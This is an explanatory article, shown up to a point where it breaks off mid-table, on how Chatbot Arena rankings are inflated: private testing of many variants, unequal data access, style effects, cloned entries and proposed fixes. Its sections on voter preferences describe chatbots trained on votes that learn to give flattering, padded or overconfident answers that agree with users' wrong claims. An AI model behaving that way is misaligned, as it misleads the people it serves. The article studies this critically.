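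Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, a Canadian developer, and a ninth worked at the Allen Institute for AI. Arena ranks models from both. Cohere sells to businesses, and its co-founder Nick Frosst had already said that the ranking doesn't show whether a model suits them, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. LMArena hoped to earn money from the developers the paper criticised. The authors disclosed Cohere's entries and listed the code names they had found, inviting developers to correct any mistakes.

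### How the researchers found the hidden models

In November 2024 Cohere's researchers noticed that Aya Expanse, an open-weight model they had submitted, was appearing in few battles. While asking the organisers why, they learned that some developers were testing several variants at once. They then collected records of about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. They say their review covers January 2024 to April 2025, though some of the battles date from 2023.

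These records left out the private tests because LMArena removed those battles before releasing the data. So the team wrote a script that entered about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025 and asked both models who they were. If an unlisted model replied that Meta had trained it, the team counted it as Meta's. The script collected 5,864 battles. It should not have affected the ranking, because it always voted for a tie and LMArena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

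The researchers found private models from ten developers, and 14 more that they couldn't link to a developer. Meta had 27 on the main text ranking, Google had ten and Amazon seven. A smaller search of the ranking for models that interpret images found another 16 from Meta. The paper says in places that Meta tested all 27 in a single month, but its table shows two of them on the site in February and most of the others in March.

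A model's answers about who made it are imperfect evidence, since a model that another company builds on Llama can also name Meta. Answers from the model code-named "kronus" named Meta 73 times, but those from seven others, each called "unicorn-engine" with a number, did so only 18 times in total. Without those seven, the count of Meta models would still be 20 rather than 27. LMArena contested many of the paper's figures but not the count of 27.

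### How picking the highest score inflates it

Suppose a developer tests N variants that all have the same true Arena score μ. Each measured score differs from μ by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will exceed μ on average by an amount that depends on N and σ.

For errors that follow the normal curve, write Φ(z) for the chance that one error falls below z standard deviations. The chance that all N errors fall below that level is Φ(z) multiplied by itself N times. At z = 1.5, Φ is 0.933, and 0.933 to the tenth power is almost exactly one half. So with ten equal variants, the best score will be at least 1.5σ too high half the time. Averaging over all outcomes gives the expected highest score:

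$$E[\text{highest score}] = \mu + m_N\,\sigma, \qquad m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. The multiplier m is 1.54 for ten variants and 2.00 for 27, so with an error of 10 points, the highest score is about 15 points too high for ten variants and 20 points too high for 27.

The error is 10 points after about 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, and the inflation drops to 10 points for ten variants and 13 for 27. Inflation of this size only slightly changes the chance of winning a battle. But in March 2026, 56 points separated first place from twentieth, or about three points per place, so 20 points of inflation could move a model up about seven places.

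### Luck and real quality

For identical variants, Singh and colleagues nearly agree with LMArena on the size of the effect. LMArena put it at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and the formula above gives 14. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case because they use an approximation, √(2 ln N), that is too high when the number of variants is small.

The paper's headline figure was much larger, a gain of about 100 points in an early version. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the authors had drawn scores at random from a bell curve whose width they had chosen, without simulating any votes. The authors now generate battles and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them, and they report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. (A summary box in the revised paper still gives 100 points for ten variants.) The result still depends on how different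 the authors make the variants. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than voting noise alone would produce after a few thousand votes.

If the variants really differ, the one with the highest score is probably also better, at least by the voters' standards. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true scores. The winner's expected lead over the average variant then has two parts:

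$$m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{m_N\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{better model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{m_N\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

Votes cast after release are independent of the luck that got the variant chosen. If Arena pools them with the test votes, only the part of the variant's score that came from luck shrinks, in proportion to the test votes' share of the total. The table shows this for the best of 27 variants, each tested with 1,200 votes.

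| Winner's expected lead over the average variant | At release | After 1,200 fresh votes | After 10,800 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants equally good (τ = 0) | 20 points, all luck | 10 points | 2 points |
| Variants differ (τ = 20) | 45 points, 9 of them luck | 40 points | 37 points |

With enough votes, the chosen model's score is correct, so Singh and colleagues are mistaken to call the entire lead "selection bias" and to conclude that it never vanishes when variants differ. LMArena was right to say that helping developers find the version people like best is a proper use of a benchmark.

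LMArena, by contrast, understated the effect when it said that any non-trivial boost had to come from "substantial model improvements". By its own estimate, the boost was 11 points, which would have moved a model up three or four places in March 2026. The inflation is also greatest at launch, when companies advertise their rank. LMArena says it used to list privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, including votes cast during testing. With that many votes, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 16 points too high. Meta's variants were probably not equally good, and some may have been candidates for different products, so nobody can say how much of Meta's score was luck.

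LMArena first responded publicly that "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly". Willison was disappointed because a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest and withdraw the others. He added that the hidden scores would help the public judge how well a company builds models. A company that succeeds once in 27 attempts has shown less skill than one that succeeds on its first, but they look the same in the ranking.

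Singh and colleagues also simulated two developers, one of which had slightly weaker models on average. The weaker developer finished higher when it could test several models and publish the best, while its rival had to enter a single model without testing it first. The result depends on only one developer having that choice.

### Two copies of one model

The researchers also tried the strategy on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that handles images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

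LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, and two copies measured that imprecisely will differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer exploits this same noise by publishing the better result, so LMArena's reply supports the paper's argument, though it does rule out any suggestion that the site had treated the copies differently.

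A second trial used two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that Cohere had considered as final candidates. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. Cohere's internal tests had rated both highly, and a developer in that position could reasonably let voters decide. The 50-point simulation depends on how much a typical developer's candidates differ, and two versions of one model are too few to show that.

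### Who could run private tests

Sara Hooker, a co-author and then a Cohere vice-president, told TechCrunch in an interview quoted by Slashdot that "only a handful" of companies had been told about private testing. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It told The Decoder that it tried to satisfy every request within its capacity.

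The policy partly supports LMArena. LMSYS (2024) stated openly that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw a model before the test finished. It did not mention testing many variants of one model in parallel. In its reply, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that this was allowed, conceding that the existing text hadn't made it clear.

Private testing was not limited to large companies. The start-up Reka and the Chinese developer StepFun each had one private model on the site. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic groups and inferred that only some developers knew they could test privately. That is possible, but universities also release few models and have less reason to keep them secret.

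LMArena's best counterexample was Cohere itself. LMArena said it had helped the company test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The comparison leaves out Meta, Google and Amazon, the three heaviest users of private testing by the paper's count. The authors also say Cohere began private testing only to run their experiments.

This evidence doesn't prove that LMArena refused anyone private testing. But a service available on request favours developers who know what to request, and formal access doesn't help a group that can afford to train only one version. Private testing was already common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones.

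### How often voters saw each model

Private tests also use votes that could go to public models. Singh and colleagues found that the highest share of a day's battles involving any one model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only about 3% for Reka and the Allen Institute.

Each of these figures is the highest of a set of noisy daily measurements, so they are inflated in the same way the paper describes. OpenAI's 34% comes from 34 of 100 battles on the day after it released GPT-4.5. Developers with more models also had more chances to record a high figure. But the noise is far too small to explain a tenfold difference.

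LMArena pointed to its policy of showing the best models more often, whoever made them. That can explain some of the gap between public models, but not Google's 34%, which was for "enigma", an unreleased model with no rank. Reka's 3% was also for an unreleased model. LMArena gave extra weight to new models, but under its published rules that weight was the same for every developer. LMArena's reply doesn't explain why the two private tests got such different exposure.

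The differences were smaller over the whole period. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, filled 61.4% of the places in battles. LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at only 8.8%, and said the true share was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only models with fully open licences. Including open-weight models such as Llama brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The average share per model was 0.52% for closed models, 0.36% for open-weight models and 0.22% for fully open ones.

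Besides widening a model's margin of error, fewer battles give its developer fewer users' prompts to learn from, which may matter more.

### Models that stopped appearing

In spring 2025, LMArena's code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues checked activity between 3 March and 23 April and found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. These models, which they call "silently deprecated", kept their scores but received hardly any new votes.

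The contrast between 205 and 47 is overstated, because the 205 seem to include models from the official list. The paper reports that 64% of the silently retired models were open, which would be 131 of the 205, but the data contain only 124 open models. The paper's percentages for each type of licence imply that LMArena had silently retired roughly 170 models, still more than three times the official number. About 88% of open-weight and 89% of fully open models were inactive, compared with 80% of closed ones.

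Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain. A fit that assumes each model's strength is fixed works best when the kind of question stays the same. But the questions on Arena changed, and prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that retired in 2023 keeps a score based on that year's questions.

The authors simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. If both tasks came up equally often, B would win 55% of its battles with D. But if D retired before the second task became common, B's recorded win rate against D would be close to 90%, and the fit would give B too high a score. Model C gained in the same way. Model A was scored too low because it did better against D on the second task and never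 got those wins. Removing D changed the order of the remaining models.

The win rates chosen for the simulation reverse sharply between tasks, so the result shows that the distortion can happen but not how large it is on Arena.

They also warn that rankings can be unreliable when too few battles link the models. If no model in one group has ever faced a model in another, the votes can't show which group is stronger. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the method also fails if one group wins every battle against the other, because the best-fitting gap between them is then infinite. In the authors' simulation of seven models with few links between them, the method ranked the four weaker ones in the wrong order.

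The paper doesn't show that Arena's own record had split up in this way. Old battles still connect retired models with current ones, and Arena confirmed in August 2025 that it continued to include those battles in the calculation. The change in users' questions is the more realistic danger.

### The conference version

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later in 2025. The abstract on the conference site no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI. It describes "one provider" that tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". Readers could take this to mean that Meta released the second-placed model, which it didn't. The estimates of how much data the top companies received are unchanged.

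In their conference slides, Singh and colleagues kept all the main findings, including those on private testing, sampling and removals, and named the companies with high sampling rates. They did not withdraw their central claim, but in the current full text they answer two of LMArena's complaints by printing the confidence intervals for the identical copies and treating identical and differing variants separately.

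### The rules before and after

The table compares the policy of May 2024, LMArena's revision of 27 May 2025 (a month after the paper came out), and the text in force in late October 2026.

| Rule | May 2024 | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants per developer | Not mentioned | Several allowed, no fixed limit | Several allowed, no fixed limit |
| Withdrawing a model during a private test | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
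| Results of private tests | Sent only to the developer | Sent only to the developer | Sent only to the developer |
| Warning on scores that include test votes | None | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel | "Preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes, for any number of variants |
| Retired models | No public list promised | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |
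| Votes released to the public | 20% | All votes behind the ranking, from July 2025 | "A fraction" |

After Llama 4, LMArena promised new rules in the statement that Willison reproduced, but its 2024 policy already contained the most relevant one, which limited the public ranking to models that third parties could use. LMArena broke this rule when it ranked Meta's experimental version second. It nevertheless wrote that publishing results only for publicly available models had "always been our policy".

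The May 2025 revision still didn't require the released model to match the tested one. By 30 April 2026 Arena had added this requirement for models that appear in the ranking before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical and release the model within two weeks. If they differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. This rule would have caught the Llama 4 substitution. But the policy mentions written confirmation only for these early listings, not for models that developers test under a code name and list after release.

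Arena now requires a public model in every battle, and at least a fifth of battles must be between two public models, so up to four-fifths can include a model being tested privately. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and publish the score whatever the developer wants, but a developer can still stop a private test early.

Singh and colleagues asked for a strict limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena adopted neither. It did publish the list of retired models, and its warning label now covers any privately tested model, though the policy no longer specifies how many new votes are needed to remove the label. Readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried before releasing the one in the table. In 2025, LMArena promised to release every vote behind the ranking, which would have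 let outsiders recalculate a model's score from votes cast after its release, but the current policy doesn't include that promise.

Arena could remove the luck by leaving votes from private testing out of the public score. The score would start with a wide margin of error, but a developer's choice among variants would no longer inflate it. Arena did a similar calculation in July 2026, when it rescored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its specialised rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards, about three weeks after the model first appeared in the tables. It gave no reason for the change.

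## Training models for what voters like

Private testing helps a developer choose among models it has already built. The developer can also train a model to give answers that win more votes. This breaks no rules, and the added votes don't come from luck.

### From votes to training data

The developer starts by collecting prompts, pairs of answers and votes from the site. It uses them to train a second model, known as a reward model, to predict how people will vote. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model produces a score for the answer. The developer usually trains it with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two chatbots.

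The reward model can also score answers nobody has voted on, so the developer can have its chatbot write thousands of answers, score them, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method is to train the chatbot to imitate answers that won. Singh and colleagues also mention less direct uses, such as looking at the prompts to decide how much code or Russian to put in the ordinary training data, or generating artificial examples that resemble the prompts.

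A chatbot trained to win votes learns to write whatever voters reward, whether that is correct code or long answers.

Developers rarely disclose whether they train on Arena data. Meta admitted tuning its experimental Llama 4 for the ranking but didn't say what data it used. LMArena says it shares some of its data with developers to help them improve their models from its community's perspective.

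### Who gets the data

A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers has to rely on public data or ask Arena for data. Under the policy Singh and colleagues examined, the developer could request 20% of the data from its own models' battles.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. All 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

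These percentages understate how many prompts the largest companies saw, because they are shares of the places in battles and each battle has two places. With random pairing, a company that fills 20.4% of the places takes part in about 37% of battles, and one that fills 19.2% takes part in about 35%. But two companies can receive the same prompt, so OpenAI's large share didn't by itself deprive anyone else of data.

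Private testing gives a developer more of the site's prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three.

LMArena argues that old prompts do little to help prepare a model, because about 70% of each month's prompts are new. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 20% of the prompts on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts were repeated word for word in January.

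The two sides' figures are fairly close, but neither settles the matter, because a developer can learn that voters like headings without seeing next month's questions.

### Cohere's fine-tuning experiment

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training three versions of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version went through 1,300 training steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples. The versions differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

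The team then gave each version the 500 English prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's researchers had assembled from difficult user questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one. The team also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to check unrelated skills.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
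|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, the paper's headline figure. If human voters had produced these results, the third version would have scored about 204 Arena points above the first. Most of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data.

No human voted, however. LMArena objected that the experiment doesn't support a claim about Arena scores, because a static test with an AI judge doesn't represent the live site. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. That correlation is a good reason to use the test for ordinary models, but it doesn't guarantee that a model tuned on Arena data will please voters as much as it pleases the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with people on Chatbot Arena data and found systematic differences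 over length, bold text and creativity. Cohere could have entered the three versions on the live site, where it was already running private tests. A couple of thousand votes for each would have been enough to detect a gap half that size.

The MMLU results are also weaker evidence than *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests. The paper concludes that the gains on Arena didn't carry over to other tasks. But the scores don't fall steadily as Arena data increases, and the 0.6-point difference between the first and third versions is about what chance would produce on an exam of some 14,000 questions. A multiple-choice exam can't reward a clearer explanation, either. The experiment shows that Arena data didn't teach the model more facts, but it leaves open whether the model's answers to ordinary questions had become more useful or only more attractive.

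### Adjusting for style

In August 2024 Arena's operators tried to measure how much of a model's score came from the presentation of its answers. Users had been asking why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features of each answer to the score calculation: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items.

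For each battle and each feature, the method takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum:

$$z = \frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens thus count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. After rescaling these values so that the four features are comparable, LMSYS added them to the Bradley-Terry model:

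$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The fit estimates the models' strengths ξ and the style effects γ together. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which predict how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Length mattered most, with an effect of 0.249. Between two equally strong models with the same formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point advantage in Arena score. The effects of lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, or 3 to 5 points each. These effects looked larger when LMSYS did not control for length, because long answers usually have more formatting.

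| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The three models that had shared sixth place ended up as many as 14 places apart. The new order was closer to what some experienced users had been saying. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, had noticed small models with "little to no real-world knowledge" near the top, according to The Decoder.

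Style control adjusts only for the features it measures, and the original version measured four, none of which was tone. Arena later found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A developer that trained its model to sound very positive would have kept that advantage under the original adjustment.

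### Padding and explanation

Suppose a user asks why their loan payment went up. One model replies with two correct sentences, and another shows the calculation line by line at three times the length. If voters choose the second answer because they can follow it, the regression records only that a longer answer won, just as it would if the extra length were padding. The estimated effect of length therefore combines helpful detail with padding, and adjusting for it lowers the score of every model that writes long answers, including those whose extra length helps.

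LMSYS acknowledged the problem, giving the example of an answer that shows its reasoning step by step, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. More votes wouldn't allow the regression to separate the two explanations, because the data never include the same content presented in two ways.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a preference arena run by the French government, where Zilinskas works. Adjusting for formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. If the adjustments removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes.

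Style control didn't bring the leaderboard ranking closer to benchmark results. Across 38 models that Epoch AI had also rated on its index of many benchmarks, the index's correlation with the unadjusted ranking was 0.72. It fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks the researchers used, though every change was within the margin of error. These results undermine the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability, but they don't make the unadjusted ranking better, since those benchmarks don't measure how well a model explains things. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which at least shows readers which models' ranks depend on the adjustment.

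### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI, an Arena competitor that sells human evaluations to AI developers, reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It claims that voters skim responses for two seconds and pick whatever looks impressive.

Its two examples are convincing. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In the other, voters preferred an answer that misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz* over one that placed it correctly.

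The 52% is much harder to interpret, because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or what it did with ties. If the reviewers simply had to name the better of two answers, 52% disagreement is about what random votes would produce. But random votes would also give all models about the same score, and Arena's scores differ by hundreds of points.

Other checks found more agreement. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, three experts reviewed 100 votes and agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement was even higher in the site's founding paper, though the battles there were lopsided. Surge may have found less agreement because it counted ties as disagreements or picked close battles, where careful readers would also disagree with one another. Surge's figure also doesn't measure how often a wrong answer wins, since a reviewer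 can disagree with a vote for reasons other than factual error.

### Confident, flattering and wrong answers

The best evidence on wrong answers comes from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026). The three economists had an AI model score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10 in 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. They then estimated how much accuracy and style each affected the vote.

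Accuracy mattered most, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. When both answers had the same style and came from the same model, one scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy beat one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, but a 10 beat a 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, or roughly three times as long, won 60% of the time.

Together, these estimates imply that, for an average user and prompt, an answer that scores 7 for accuracy but is three times as long as a perfect one should beat it with about 52% of the votes. If the longer answer scores 6, the two are about even, and if it scores 4, it loses clearly. A developer that trains on such votes would have reason to avoid serious errors but little reason to remove small ones if its model could write more instead. Some of the extra length was presumably useful, though, so the calculation doesn't show that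 voters were fooled.

Voters also slightly preferred confident answers. A tentative answer won about 47% of the time against an otherwise identical confident one. That small penalty discourages developers from training models to express doubt when doubt is justified.

Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight. This estimate assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer them. The AI judge also makes mistakes, so some voters who seemed indifferent to accuracy may have judged it better than the AI did.

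Many conversations contain no factual claims. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations, most of them about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate, but most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong figures or invented titles by real authors, and a reader is unlikely to catch them without looking them up.

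The evidence on flattery is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, examined whether voters favour answers that agree with them. In 12,759 Chatbot Arena examples in which the user had made a claim, the winning answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. The researchers concluded that the preference was weak and appeared mostly where agreement was appropriate.

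Their Arena figures fit the second part of that conclusion poorly. When a user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer had a margin of 14.2 percentage points. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the margin was 23.4 points, the largest in the categories they list for Arena. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 cases, so the exact margins are uncertain. Even so, someone who wrongly denies fault in a quarrel seems more likely to vote for the chatbot that takes their side. Meta also trains models on human preferences, so it has an interest in the finding that such data do little harm.

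*Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Arena voters didn't favour polite answers, unlike people in the other preference datasets it compared.

Experiments outside Arena suggest that people can enjoy flattery without noticing its effects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes studies in which participants rated flattering answers higher in quality and became more certain of their views. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which advice from a measurably flattering model made people's decisions more accurate on average, and it found little evidence that users' choices pushed models towards more harmful flattery.

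### When a vote is a good guide

LMArena replies that models are meant to learn to please voters. When testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences", it wrote, "that's a positive thing!"

Chatbots exist to help people, so there are good reasons to train them for what voters like. A developer that discovers users want worked examples can build a better product. Voters also reward ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena votes to estimate how much users had gained as models improved. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and 71% of the gain for coding.

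Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, accepts that training on preferences can be legitimate and objects only to unequal access. The paper proposes that Arena release all its data so that every developer can train on the same votes. This would help small developers and make clear that a high score means only that the community likes a model. It would also let every developer tune its models to the same tastes, so it wouldn't show whether those tastes are worth serving.

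LMArena's argument works only if a vote reflects what the user wants, and that depends on what the user can judge before voting. Someone who asks for a birthday poem knows whether they like it, and no later check will prove them wrong. A programmer can run the code before voting. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. The user with the cake pans would have discovered the mistake only when the batter didn't fill the larger one, long after voting. A mistake about a medicine or a contract may take months to appear, and a user who got bad advice about a quarrel may never find out that it was bad.

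The French data hint that first impressions fade in longer conversations. When users voted after a single exchange, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% after two or more exchanges. Vocabulary variety, which a reader notices only by reading, mattered almost as much in longer conversations as in short ones. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have been more careful readers from the start. Arena could learn more by asking some voters to judge the same two answers again after checking them.

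Even if every vote were carefully considered, a model tuned to the average vote would not suit everyone. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that voters like emoji on average but that 46% of users dislike them. In their simulations, 53% of users were best served by a model other than the one that was best for the average user. When they told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro what a particular user liked, they predicted that the user would prefer the resulting answers to its ordinary ones 68% of the time. Adapting to individual users in this way does not improve a developer's rank on Arena, because its model answers voters whose individual preferences it does not know.

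## Submitting several copies of one model

A developer whose model does well with voters can improve its chances of a high rank by entering the model twice. The two copies will get slightly different scores by luck, and the developer can advertise the better one. Cohere's researchers saw such a difference when they entered one small model under two names. Unlike private testing, submitting clones works even if every entry stays public. Hays and colleagues at MIT worked out when clones help a developer and proposed a ranking method that would make them nearly useless.

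### The game

In their setup, each developer has a fixed set of different models and decides how many copies of each to enter. Entering is free, and the site can't detect which entries are copies. Users cast the same number of votes, s, on every pair of entries. The site then fits the Bradley-Terry model and ranks the entries by score, without ties.

Developers care only about first places, either overall or in a narrower class such as open-weight models. A developer gives each ranking L a weight ν(L), and the weights add up to 1. Its payoff is the total weight of the rankings it leads:

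$$u = \sum_L \nu(L)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{one of its models leads } L]$$

A copy that finishes last doesn't hurt the developer if another copy finishes first. The researchers expect similar results whenever a developer cares more about its best placing than its average one.

In this game, as Arena's method assumes, each vote is an independent draw with the Bradley-Terry probability, so no voter is careless, biased or dishonest. Earlier research showed that copies can distort such rankings when groups of voters have different preferences. Here all voters have the same preferences, and copies help only because the number of votes is limited.

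### Extra luck and a changed field

Suppose developers A and B have one model each, and the two are equally strong. Each developer leads half the time. If A enters a clone, there are three equally strong entries, each of which leads a third of the time, so A now leads two-thirds of the time. Hays and colleagues call this extra chance the "lottery ticket" effect. If n developers have equally good models and one of them enters k copies, its chance of leading is

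$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

With 20 developers, five copies raise that chance from 5% to 21%, and 20 copies raise it to 51%.

B can respond by submitting a clone of its own model, which puts both developers back at one half. But if the total number of votes is fixed, each of the four entries gets half as many votes as each of the original two did, so its margin of error grows by 41% and the ranking becomes less reliable.

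A clone also competes against the models already on the site, including its own original. Those battles slightly change every model's estimated score, which can help or hurt the developer. The researchers call this the "new competitor" effect and show that it becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

### When a clone pays

Their main theorem concerns models that have a real but uncertain chance of winning. On rankings with a total weight of at least ε, the chance that such a model comes first and the chance that another developer does must both be at least δ. They prove that, for any fixed ε and δ, entering one more copy raises the developer's expected payoff if there are enough models and enough votes per pair.

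Both conditions make sense, because submitting copies doesn't help a model that has no chance of winning or one that is certain to win. With more votes, fewer models meet these conditions, because true differences in strength decide more of the ranks.

The published proof contains a mistake, however. Let p be the chance that one of the developer's existing entries beats every rival, and q the chance that the clone does. The proof uses p + q − pq as a lower bound on the chance that at least one of them does. In the example with A and B, p and q are both one half, so the bound is three-quarters, but the correct chance is two-thirds. The bound would hold if the clone were no more likely to succeed when the original does, but both are more likely to succeed when B is unlucky. The mistake exaggerates the gain. The theorem probably still holds with a smaller gain, because the clone sometimes leads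 when the original doesn't.

### Simulations with Arena's scores

To estimate the effect on the real site, the researchers simulated votes for six of Arena's largest rankings, treating its published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They gave every pair of models the average number of votes for that ranking. For each model in turn, they then added one to five clones and recorded the rank of the best copy.

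Submitting a single clone moved some models up seven places or more. The largest average gains, about eight places, were on the Expert, Coding and Multiturn rankings, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. Gains on the main text ranking were much smaller. Each additional clone also helped, but a little less than the one before.

The models that gained most were in crowded parts of the ranking, where a few points move a model many places. The very best models gained almost nothing, partly because scores are further apart at the top and partly because a model that never falls below third can rise by at most two places. These results don't fit the theory well, because it counts only first places. In that game, moving from 40th to 32nd has no value unless it also puts the model at the top of a narrower class.

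The simulations may understate the gains for new models, because they give every model the same number of votes. An equal split of the 9.2 million votes on the text ranking of 22 November 2026 would give each model about 43,000. But Arena's table from about the same time shows that the leading model had only 4,273 votes and a margin of error of 10 points either way. If two equally good copies had that margin, the higher of their scores would be about 3 points too high on average. On one of Arena's narrower rankings, where the leader had 605 votes and a margin of 25 points, the higher score would be about 7 points too high.

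### You-Rank-We-Rank

The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each developer to rank its own entries. The site calculates scores as usual, then lowers any score that contradicts the developer's order. Writing Ŝ for the original scores, the corrected score of model j is

$$\check{S}_j = \min\{\hat{S}_k : k = j \text{ or the developer ranks } k \text{ above } j\}$$

If a developer ranks its models in the order X, Y, Z and they score 1,490, 1,505 and 1,480, Y's score drops to 1,490 and the other two keep theirs. X stays ahead of Y because the developer's order breaks the tie.

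In the example with two rivals, suppose A ranks copy A1 above copy A2. The three entries are equally strong, so all six orderings of their scores are equally likely.

| Order of original scores | Leader by original scores | Leader under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | A | A |
| A1, B, A2 | A | A |
| A2, A1, B | A | A |
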